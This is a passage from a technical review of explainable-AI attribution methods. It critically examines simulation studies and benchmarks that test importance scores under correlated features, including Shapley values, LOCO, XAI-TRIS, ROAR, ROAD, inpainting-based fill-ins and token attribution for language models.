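The random choice of feature orders offers a simpler explanation. Gnasso's method divides the data into three parts and samples 30 orders instead of using all of them. At correlation 0.9, $x_1$ explains 8.41 units of variance when it comes before $x_2$ but only 0.76 when it comes after, so the score depends heavily on how many sampled orders put $x_1$ first. If all rows in a part share the same 30 orders, as the notation suggests, this adds a standard deviation of

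$$\frac{(8.41 - 0.76)/2}{\sqrt{90}} = 0.40,$$

which extra rows can't reduce and the reported standard error doesn't include. Combining it with the reported errors predicts standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the observed 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

Gnasso checked whether using more than 30 orders would help and found no material improvement, but that check used independent features, whose contributions are the same in every order. With five features, using all 120 orders would avoid the problem. Gnasso instead recommends giving strongly correlated features a joint score or estimating the standard error by resampling.

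In another experiment, Gnasso used a Gaussian copula on data with a different form of dependence, in which the two features are most strongly related when both are low. The intervals contained the true scores 80% and 88% of the time. Gnasso attributes the low coverage to the wrong copula. But the dependence was also strong, equivalent in rank correlation to normal features with a correlation of 0.87, and coverage was even lower with the right copula at a correlation of 0.9. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much using the wrong copula reduced coverage.

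### Recovering importance with tabular foundation models

TabPFN can also serve as the prediction model itself. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether its importance scores then reflect the population the data came from. They used three separate targets, each paired with a method designed to estimate it.

One of their examples shows why this matters. Let the outcome be $x_1x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features, and let $x_3$ be an unused feature that has correlation 0.9 with $x_1$. The correct answers are:

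| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added value once the others are known | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

The product is symmetric in $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $x_3$ can partly replace $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores much lower on the last two targets. A study that scored LOCO against the bottom row would record errors for all three features even if LOCO worked perfectly.

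Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net. They used samples of 200 and 1,000 rows, 10 and 50 normally distributed features, correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 within selected pairs, and four kinds of outcome: linear, threshold, nonlinear and pure interaction. They repeated each of the 48 resulting scenarios 50 times. Some pairs contained two features that affected the outcome, and others contained one that did and a proxy that didn't.

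They measured each feature's predictive value on its own by training a model on that feature alone. They used LOCO for added value and conditional SAGE for the Shapley target. The table gives some of the average results.

| Target and outcome | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone, nonlinear | Share of relevant features found | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
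| Value alone, nonlinear | Error in relative scores | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 |
| Added value, interaction | Error in relative scores | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
| Shapley, nonlinear | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

The foundation models' advantage is clearest for a feature's predictive value on its own, and it largely disappears for the Shapley target. Part of the advantage may come from how the study tuned the boosted trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the trees' settings once, using all the features, and kept them for models trained on a single feature. Those settings can make a single-feature model fit noise. In the pure interaction scenarios, no feature has any true predictive value on its own, but the absolute scores from boosted trees totaled 1.7 to 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with about 0.07 times for TabPFN-3 and 0.32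 times for TabICLv2.

Better predictions didn't always come with better importance scores. On average, the foundation models predicted interaction outcomes much more accurately than the boosted trees did. Yet with 1,000 rows, 50 features and correlation 0.9, LOCO found only 67% of the relevant features with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, compared with an average of 75% for boosted trees.

The elastic net's results partly reflect the model's own limits. It did well on linear outcomes, but for pure interactions LOCO found only about 37% of the features that affect the outcome, because a linear model can't represent a product. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measured the total error without separating the model's error from the importance method's, so a low score in their study isn't by itself evidence of a skewed attribution.

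### What artificial distributions leave out

The experimenter's choice of distribution can determine which method performs best, as it did when the features changed from normal to Burr. With real data, the distribution is unknown. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave SAGE the true conditional distribution, so their results don't include the error of estimating it. Gnasso's method had to estimate the correlations, but in most of the experiments it used the correct family of distributions.

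The dependence in these simulations is also simpler than in most real tables. Hooker and Mentch correlate one pair of features, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use separate pairs, so each feature is correlated with at most one other. Real tables can contain ten near-copies of a measurement, or a total alongside the columns that add up to it, as in the mortgage data. Aas and colleagues correlate all their features, but in their experiments with normally distributed features, every pair has the same correlation.

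The need for a known answer also limits the size of the problems. The number of feature sets grows so quickly with the number of features that the simulations of exact conditional Shapley values here use at most ten features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could calculate the true values for 50 features because their features form small independent blocks, but running SAGE on that many took too much computation.

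Finally, the experimenter sets the correlation. Hooker and Mentch show that a correlation of 0.9 can reorder a forest's importance ranking when the outcome is linear and nearly free of noise, but simulations can't establish how often a forest trained on hospital or bank records faces the same conditions. That requires examining the records.

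## Neural networks tested against known attributions

Copying the correlations from real records and inventing only the outcome makes a simulation more realistic. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, did this with maps of sea-surface temperature. They trained neural networks to predict the invented outcome, then compared gradient and perturbation attributions with the rule that had generated it.

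### Ocean maps with a known score for every cell

The design comes from an earlier benchmark by Mamalakis and co-workers. It starts with monthly maps of how far the sea surface was above or below its normal temperature. Each map has 18 by 32 cells, and 460 of them are ocean. Krell and colleagues measured the correlations between these cells in the real maps and drew artificial maps from a normal distribution with the same correlations. The outcome for each map is a sum with one term per cell:

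$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{460} C_i(x_i).$$

Each $C_i$ is a randomly drawn piecewise linear curve. The true attribution of cell $i$ is its term, $C_i(x_i)$. This is exact for $F$ and approximate for a network that has learned $F$.

To strengthen the dependence, they repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, $J$:

$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i J.$$

The weights $w_i$ rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives nine levels of correlation. As written, the formula gives two originally uncorrelated cells a correlation of 0.10 at the first level, 0.70 at the fourth, 0.94 at the sixth and more than 0.999 at the ninth.

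At each level, ten networks were trained on each of four dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps). The ten differed only in their random starting weights, and all 360 networks had six hidden layers.

They then explained each network's predictions on 100 validation maps with input times gradient and with KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP used 10,000 model evaluations per map, because with 5,000 or fewer its scores changed from one run to the next. They measured agreement by correlating the scores with the true attributions across the cells of each map, which ignores the overall scale of the scores.

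The plain gradient served only as a check, since it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. LIME was also tried but left out of the analysis because its scores had practically no agreement with the true attributions.

### Steady averages and a wider spread

With 1,000 training maps, average agreement with the known attributions did not fall as correlation increased. It rose at first, which Krell and colleagues suspect is because more uniform maps make the prediction problem easier. But agreement varied much more between explanations as correlation increased, and this variation rose sharply at the sixth correlation level. From that level on, explanations were often good, but more of them were poor than at weaker levels. Correlation also spread the attributions over more cells, which makes an attribution map harder to read.

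Larger training sets reduced the variation. With a million maps, both methods closely matched the true attributions at every level of correlation. But a thousand monthly maps take 83 years to collect, and a million would take 83,000.

The outcome has no noise, so even small differences between neighbouring cells carry information about their separate curves. With enough examples, a network can use these differences to learn which cell matters. Measurement noise would make this harder, and the experiment doesn't show how many more maps training would then require.

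Input times gradient and KernelSHAP gave very similar results, but the design makes that likely. For a sum of separate functions, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give each cell $C_i(x_i) - C_i(0)$. These three methods can disagree only to the extent that the trained network departs from such a sum. Input times gradient can differ from them even on the true function. If a curve starts at zero with slope 1 and has slope 3 beyond $x = 1$, then at $x = 2$ the other methods give $C(2) - C(0) = 4$, while input times gradient gives $2 \times 3 = 6$.

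### Did the networks differ, or did the methods fail?

The spread may widen because correlation lets equally accurate networks learn different functions, or because it makes the attribution methods less accurate. Krell and colleagues favour the first explanation because two measures of faithfulness, which compare attributions with a network's own behaviour, did not fall as correlation increased.

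The first measure sets 50 random cells to zero and records the change in the network's output. It repeats this 30 times and checks whether the changes match the summed attributions of the zeroed cells. The second measure replaces one cell at a time with each of five fixed values and checks whether cells with larger attributions cause larger changes in the output on average.

Both measures therefore use the kind of altered inputs that dependence makes unrealistic. For the duplicated temperatures, the scores (11, −10) exactly match the effects of zeroing each column, so they are perfectly faithful by the first measure. The scores for every other function in that family are also perfectly faithful by this measure, although all of the functions make the same predictions on real data.

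The steady faithfulness scores are good evidence that the attributions still described how each network responded to replaced inputs. They don't show that the networks responded differently to realistic maps. Networks that predict accurately must give nearly the same outputs on realistic maps, so much of the difference between their outputs probably comes from input changes that rarely or never occur in the data. Exact conditional Shapley values would therefore be nearly the same for all of these networks.

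The two explanations are hard to separate because correlation between input features leaves part of the network's function undetermined, and both gradient and perturbation scores reflect that part. Someone who wants to know how one network responds can accept the scores, but a climate scientist who wants to know which parts of the ocean matter could reach a different conclusion after retraining the same network from new starting weights.

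The experiment also uses an additive outcome, so it leaves out the errors that arise when interaction and dependence occur together. As the earlier sections showed, unrealistic replacements do no harm when a model is additive and correct everywhere. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the additive outcome and the type of network. They also describe drawing a new set of curves for each correlation level, so some differences between levels may come from the curves.

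One suggested check for real applications, where the true attributions are unknown, is to train several networks and compare their attribution scores. In the experiment, agreement among networks rose roughly in line with their agreement with the true attributions. But networks can agree on a wrong answer. If the outcome depends only on the first of two identical columns, a penalty on squared weights makes every linear model divide the weight equally between them. All the models then give attributions of (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1), although the true attribution is (1, 0).

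### Larger patches of ocean

Krell and colleagues also scored square patches of cells, from 2 by 2 up to 8 by 8, using four of the ten networks in each group to save computation. Agreement with the known attributions was substantially higher for 2-by-2 patches than for single cells, and the increase tended to be larger when correlation was stronger. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about how to divide credit between neighbouring cells, since a patch score ignores that division.

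They calculated the patch scores both by applying SHAP to whole patches and by summing the scores of single cells, and the results were almost identical. They take this as further evidence that correlation did not make SHAP inaccurate, since they would otherwise expect grouping to change the scores.

That conclusion doesn't follow. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley value divides the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved. Grouping the cells before the calculation instead of after it can therefore change a patch's total only when three or more features interact. The duplicated function also passes this test, with a total of 1 either way, however extreme its separate scores are.

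An earlier study by Krell and co-workers did find large differences between the results of different feature groupings in FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data. Changing the size of the groups could reverse the description of what the network had learned. This is consistent with a model that has complicated interactions, but the correct attributions for FogNet aren't known, so one can't tell which grouping gave the better description.

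### Suppressors in small images

An older line of research tests whether attribution methods give credit to suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 by 8 pixels from three components:

$$x = \lambda_1 a y + \lambda_2 d\rho + \lambda_3\eta.$$

Here $y$ is the class, −1 or 1, and $a$ is a pattern of two blobs on the left side of the image. The random disturbance $\rho$ has a pattern $d$, with one blob at the top left and another at the top right. The last term, $\eta$, is correlated noise across the whole image. The disturbance hides part of the signal at the top left, so a classifier can use the top right to subtract the disturbance, even though no pixel there is related to the class.

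The experiment used 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The classifiers were two logistic regressions, one built as a single-layer neural network so that methods designed for networks could run on it. At the highest signal strength, both were almost always right.

Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important if it was statistically related to the class. Their main measure of each method was the chance that it scored a randomly chosen important pixel higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect scores. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and methods that pass credit back through the network's layers did moderately well. Activation patterns, FIRM and two network methods based on activation patterns came close to 1.

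Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes credit back through the network) gave more importance to the cancelling pixels in the top right, which contained only the disturbance, than to the pixels in the bottom left, which contained only signal.

Conditional sampling doesn't prevent this error. Wilming and colleagues ran SHAP with its option for correlated features, and it still assigned importance to the suppressors in the maps averaged over all images. This agrees with the nonzero conditional score in the two-feature example.

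As in that example, the ranking of methods depends on whether the target is the classifier's response or association with the class. The study's target was association, which is close to what activation patterns measure.

In one of the study's examples, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

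Activation patterns can miss what is particular to a single prediction. The maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two network methods, were almost the same for one chosen image as for the whole dataset, and barely resembled that image. They showed where the class signal usually appears.

### Shapes on correlated backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this approach to nonlinear problems. They made images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing one or two shapes built from four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. There are four problems:

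- In the linear problem, a T appears at the top left in one class and an L at the bottom right in the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions, but the shape changes the strength of the background noise instead of being added to it.
- In the moving-shape problem, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

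Each problem has three versions, with independent noise, smoothed noise or real photographs as the background. Smoothing makes nearby pixels correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors, which a classifier uses to estimate and remove the noise that covers a shape.

Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each version and tested sixteen attribution methods on logistic regressions, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which search an image for local patterns. Their measures include the share of total importance that falls on the correct pixels and how far the importance would have to move to match the correct map.

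For most combinations of problem and network, explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The clearest drop was in the share of importance on the correct pixels in the moving-shape problem. This supports the claim that suppressors attract credit, but the comparison has a weakness. To keep the problems solvable, the study chose the signal strength separately for each background:

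| Problem | Signal weight, independent noise | Signal weight, smoothed noise | Fully connected accuracy, smoothed noise | Convolutional accuracy, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| Moving shape | 0.575 | 0.375 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Only the XOR problem has the same signal weight with both kinds of noise. In the other problems, the shapes are also fainter against the smoothed background, so correlation may not explain the whole drop.

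Neither gradient nor perturbation methods were consistently better. Within most combinations of problem, background and network, the methods performed similarly, although LIME often produced nonsensical maps. Performance varied so much across combinations that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the shapes had fixed positions but worse when the shapes moved, because an average pattern can't match a shape that moves.

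A Laplace filter, a standard edge-detection formula, beat nearly all of the sixteen methods on the moving-shape and XOR problems with smoothed noise. A smooth background has few sharp edges, so the filter finds the shapes easily. But it doesn't use the classifier, so its maps would be the same for a classifier that guessed at random. A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a method found the shapes but doesn't prove that it explained the model.

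In the XOR problem, as with the two matching coins, no single pixel gives any information about the class. XAI-TRIS therefore cannot define importance by single-pixel association alone, and it counts the shapes as important because the images were designed that way.

### Similar accuracy, different maps

In the moving-shape problem with smoothed noise, the fully connected network was right 99.5% of the time and the convolutional network 100%, yet their attribution maps differed considerably. For several methods, the convolutional network's maps assigned more importance to the shape. On the multiplicative and XOR problems, the fully connected network's maps did relatively better. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution maps for networks with similar accuracy can differ in which parts of the shape they highlight and which background pixels they wrongly credit.

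As with the ocean maps, such differences may accurately reflect differences between the networks. A fully connected network might rely more on the background to cancel noise. Crediting the background would then describe the network correctly but misidentify where the class signal is. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from an attribution error because its correct answer comes from how the images were made and is the same for both networks.

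Clark and colleagues doubt that faithfulness measures could resolve the question, since these measures can also rate attributions more highly for crediting suppressors. Their objection is valid if the user wants to find pixels related to the class. It doesn't apply to Krell and colleagues, who use such measures to check whether attribution scores describe a network's response.

### A correction for nonlinear suppressors

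Activation patterns remove suppressors from explanations of linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to extend this to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first obtains a local linear approximation with weights $w$, for example from LIME or the gradient. It then takes training examples near the explained input and measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output, $\tilde y = w^\top x$:

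$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

Nearby examples count more in the covariance and variance, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when few examples are available.

Their illustration combines a suppressor with an interaction. Two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, determine the class by whether their signs match. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is a disturbance. An ideal model removes the disturbance and multiplies the signals:

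$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1s_2.$$

The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, it is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a score as large in magnitude as that of $x_2$. Gjølbye and colleagues derive PatternLocal scores proportional to (2, 1, 0), which would remove the error.

However, the derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, while PatternLocal uses a weighted neighbourhood. Suppose the signals and the disturbance are standard normal, and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the explained input. The scores are then proportional to (2, 1.27, −0.36). A wider neighbourhood brings them closer to (2, 1, 0), and a narrower one brings them back towards the gradient. Removing suppressors more fully therefore makes PatternLocal's explanation less specific to the prediction being explained.

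PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on three of the XAI-TRIS problems: moving shapes with independent noise, and XOR with either background. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better.

PatternLocal had an advantage in this comparison because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. For each problem and signal strength, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the settings whose attributions best matched the known correct maps on separate validation images. A user with real data has no correct maps to tune against, so the results show what PatternLocal can achieve with good settings rather than in ordinary use.

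The second benchmark is closer to a medical application. It adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, and a convolutional network classifies the lesions as rounded or irregular. On the distance measure, where lower is better, PatternLocal averaged 0.166 and LIME 0.171, a small gap compared with the variation between images. Both did worse than the other attribution methods, and PatternLocal assigned about 97% of its importance to areas outside the lesions.

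Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many small scores on irrelevant patches inflated these errors, and they suggest examining only the highest-scoring patches. A doctor might use the map this way, and their example scans look better when judged by those patches. But the full results don't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

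## Removal tests on images and text

Nobody knows the correct attribution of a trained network's prediction for an ordinary photograph or paragraph, so researchers usually test attributions indirectly. They remove the pixels or words with the highest scores and check whether the prediction collapses.

The deletion test does this in steps. One sorts the features by score, removes a few more at each step, starting from the top, and runs the model each time. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after step $k$ of $K$, the result is the average drop

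$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

and a larger drop counts in the attribution's favour. Two related measures use a fixed set of top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing that set, which should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, which should be small.

Something has to fill the gaps, usually black, grey, an average colour or a blur. A drop can therefore come from lost evidence or from the strangeness of the altered input. To separate the two, let $v(S)$ be the conditional-sampling value function for the remaining features $S$. Then

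$$f(x) - f(x^{(k)}) = \big[f(x) - v(S)\big] + \big[v(S) - f(x^{(k)})\big].$$

The first bracket is how much evidence the removed features added to the remaining ones. The second is the effect of the particular fill-in. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat. Realistic replacements for one region would lower this to 0.7 on average, but a grey patch lowers it to 0.2. The test records a drop of 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the choice of grey.

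The second bracket can be large even for pixels that don't matter. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show photographs in which they deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. The classifiers changed their predictions even though most of the content stayed visible. In the paper's experiments, the usual tests often failed to separate real attribution methods from random maps.

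### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the second bracket by retraining. (She is not the Hooker who wrote about permutation importance.) Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with these gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that information has been lost.

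The experiments used three image datasets and five trained networks for each setting. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network classified 76.7% of the unaltered images correctly. Networks retrained on images with a random 90% of the pixels replaced still classified 63.5% correctly. Removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, clearly beat random removal.

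The 63.5% shows how redundant pixels are, which makes the other results hard to interpret. Suppose several scattered pixels each record an image's class, and the original network reads only one. A correct attribution ranks that pixel first. Removing it ruins the original network's predictions, but a retrained network learns to read another copy, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Removing 90% of the pixels at random leaves at least one of ten copies in 65% of images, and at least one of thirty in 96%. ROAR could therefore rate a correct attribution of this network no higher than a random one.

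A method that marked every copy would do well on ROAR, even though the network uses only one. ROAR therefore estimates what a training procedure can still learn without certain pixels, much as LOCO does for columns of a table. In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) make the related objection that the retrained network isn't the one being explained.

### The shape of the gap

Retraining creates another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the top-ranked pixels trace the outline of a bird, replacing them with one colour leaves a bird-shaped patch. A retrained network can learn to recognise the patch, so an attribution that correctly finds the bird can keep accuracy high.

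Rong et al. (2022) found that the ranking of attribution methods, including which looked best, could depend on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes it harder for the model to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four at its sides and 1/12 for the four at its corners, and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together.

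With this fill-in, the two removal orders agreed much more closely. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues skipped it, saving up to 99% of the computing time.

Replacing removed pixels with the average of their neighbours also introduces a bias. It restores nearly the whole picture when every second pixel is removed in a checkerboard pattern, but leaves a smear where the same number of pixels is removed in a single block. An attribution map with scattered high scores will therefore cause a smaller drop in model performance than a compact one, even if the pixels they highlight are equally useful.

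### Generated fill-ins

Image generators can produce more realistic replacements. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest region whose replacement would change a classifier's decision, and the smallest region that would preserve the decision if everything else were replaced. Generated replacements gave more compact maps, with fewer stray marks outside the object, than blurred or uniform ones.

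*Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) added an image generator called DeepFill to three existing perturbation methods, including LIME. The modified LIME, called LIME-G, performed about as well as ordinary LIME on a test that crops the image to its highest-scoring region.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, repeated the comparison with a newer generator, LaMa, and called their version LILI. In their example, a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, but neither LIME-G nor LIME with any of eight simple fill-ins did. The table gives their wider results, with ranges where they tried several settings.

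| Method and fill-in | Distance from real images | Mean crop score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G, DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.72 | 8.7–9.2 |
| LILI, LaMa | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.85 | 12.1–12.6 |

The first measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the distributions of real and altered images in the last layers of an image network. By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than images patched with average colour, so a generator doesn't guarantee natural inputs.

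The crop score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$, where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the classifier's probability for the cropped image. Lower is better, because a small crop that the classifier still recognises must contain the evidence. LILI's best score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which corresponds to a ratio of area to probability about 17% smaller. This gain is modest, since the middle half of the scores across the 100 images spans more than a full point, and Lindl and colleagues report no significance test. A method can also score well by finding the object, whether or not the classifier used all of it.

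### Fill-ins that put the object back

The realism measure also has a weakness, because it would give an almost perfect score to a generator that put back all the evidence that had been removed. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs with altered versions of the same photographs, so restoring every missing patch exactly would make the two sets nearly identical.

LaMa sometimes comes close to doing this. In one of their examples, the hidden patch covers three rose hips but leaves a few edge pixels visible, and LaMa used those pixels to redraw the rose hips. Widening the hidden area by 8 pixels on all sides covered them, and LaMa filled the gap with background instead.

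LILI's mean crop score was best with a 3-pixel margin (−1.82) and worst with an 8-pixel margin (−1.69), where LIME-G did slightly better (−1.74). Wide margins make patches overlap, so hiding one patch also hides part of its neighbours.

Badisa and Channappayya found the same behaviour when choosing a generator to remove parts of objects, such as an animal's head. LaMa and another generator, ZITS, tended to redraw the missing part, so they chose MI-GAN, which filled the gap with background. This makes their removals more complete but less like conditional sampling, which would usually put the head back.

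When the generator restores removed evidence, it also makes patches redundant. If an object covers two patches and the generator can redraw it from either one, the object disappears only when both are missing. Leave-one-out then gives both patches a score of zero. LIME gives each patch half of the total effect if each is missing half the time and all samples are weighted equally. The effect of removing a patch therefore depends on which other patches are missing. Lindl and colleagues see this dependence as a possible advantage, but they also suspect that it makes LILI's explanations less stable than LIME's.

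### Inpainting changes the rankings

Cohen and colleagues use inpainting to test attributions rather than to produce them. They take the top-ranked 10 to 50% of an image and use Stable Diffusion to fill that area with the classifier's second most likely class. For example, if the top prediction is "cat" and the second is "fox", Stable Diffusion paints a fox. The attribution scores only if the prediction then changes to "fox". The score depends on whether a new attribution map for "fox" highlights the repainted area or pixels that already supported "fox".

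On three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in every test that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels. When pixels were inpainted, the top method was instead either GradCAM, which combines gradients from a late layer into a coarse heat map, or FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited in the other tests from its scattered maps, because scattered gaps disturb a classifier whether or not the missing pixels matter.

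That explanation is plausible, but the new test is biased the opposite way, toward coarse maps. Stable Diffusion struggles with isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues first average the attribution scores over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. This changes a coarse map like GradCAM's very little, while a fine-grained map loses most of its detail. Painting in a fox also adds evidence instead of only removing it, so the test partly measures whether a region is a good place to draw a fox. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because, with larger areas, the generator often succeeds by adding another object.

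When people were asked which attribution maps they preferred, their answers matched the new ranking better than the old ones. This shows that the test favours maps that look sensible to people, who can't see which pixels the network used.

Badisa and Channappayya tested attribution methods on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to decide how much each patch should draw on the others. One of their measures removes a single part at a time and checks whether parts with higher scores cause larger drops. Converted to average rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the results are:

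| Network | Worst method | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| ViT-Large | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| ViT-MAE | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| ViT-DINO | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The network mattered more than the method, since the worst method on ViT-DINO did better than the best method on any other network. Generic Attribution ranked first on three networks and Beyond Intuition on ViT-MAE, and both were designed for transformers. Beyond Intuition had done best in tests with masked pixels, and Badisa and Channappayya conclude from its weaker results here that masking had given some methods an unfair advantage.

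Replacing masks with inpainting raised ViT-Base's output scores but made little difference for ViT-DINO and ViT-MAE. Badisa and Channappayya suggest this is because the latter two were trained on partial images. ViT-MAE, for example, learned by reconstructing images with most of their patches hidden. If they are right, whether a gap is unusual input depends on the network's training as well as on the image.

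### Teaching a text model what a missing word means

Researchers can control that training in text classifiers. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that removing words makes explanations depend on things users don't expect. If a classifier was never trained on reviews with words missing, its output for such a review depends partly on its random starting weights and on what it learned before it was trained on reviews.

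One remedy is to train the classifier on both complete texts and copies with random words removed, each copy keeping the original label. The classifier then learns to predict the label from the remaining words. If it learns this perfectly, its output for a shortened text is the probability of the label given those words, so no generator is needed to fill the gaps.

Like ROAR, this method changes the model, but the same model handles both complete and shortened texts and is usable in practice. The method doesn't deal with redundancy, so removing one of several negative words from a film review will still have little effect on the prediction.

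Siwon Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, leave the classifier alone and average over likely replacement words. The language model BERT estimates the probability $q(w)$ of each word $w$ in the gap, given the rest of the text. If $p(w)$ is the classifier's probability with that word in place, the average is $\bar p = \sum_w q(w)\,p(w)$. The original word $w_0$ then receives the score

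$$\log_2\frac{p(w_0)}{1 - p(w_0)} - \log_2\frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrible" a 0.98 probability of being negative. When "terrible" is removed, BERT fills the gap with "great" with probability 0.5, "fine" with 0.3 and "awful" with 0.2. The classifier gives the resulting sentences probabilities of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.97 of being negative. Their weighted average, $\bar p$, is 0.27, and "terrible" scores 7.1. The score would be lower if "awful" were more probable, as in the earlier infilling example.

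### Language models as their own fill-in

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the probabilities from those predictions to score the tokens in a prompt. If $r$ is the response, $w_0$ is the original token and $c$ is the rest of the prompt, the score is

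$$A = \log\frac{P(r \mid w_0, c)}{\sum_w P(r \mid w, c)\,P(w \mid c)}.$$

The denominator averages over every token in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts each token only from the text before it, so it doesn't directly give $P(w \mid c)$, which depends on the text both before and after the gap. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the probability of $w$ after the earlier text times the probability of the later text once $w$ is in place, and the products are rescaled to sum to 1. The replacements therefore follow the tested model's own probabilities, whereas Siwon Kim and colleagues' replacements come from a different model.

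The formula puts a ceiling on the score. The original token is one of the possible replacements, so the denominator is at least $P(r \mid w_0, c)\,P(w_0 \mid c)$, and therefore

$$A \le -\log P(w_0 \mid c).$$

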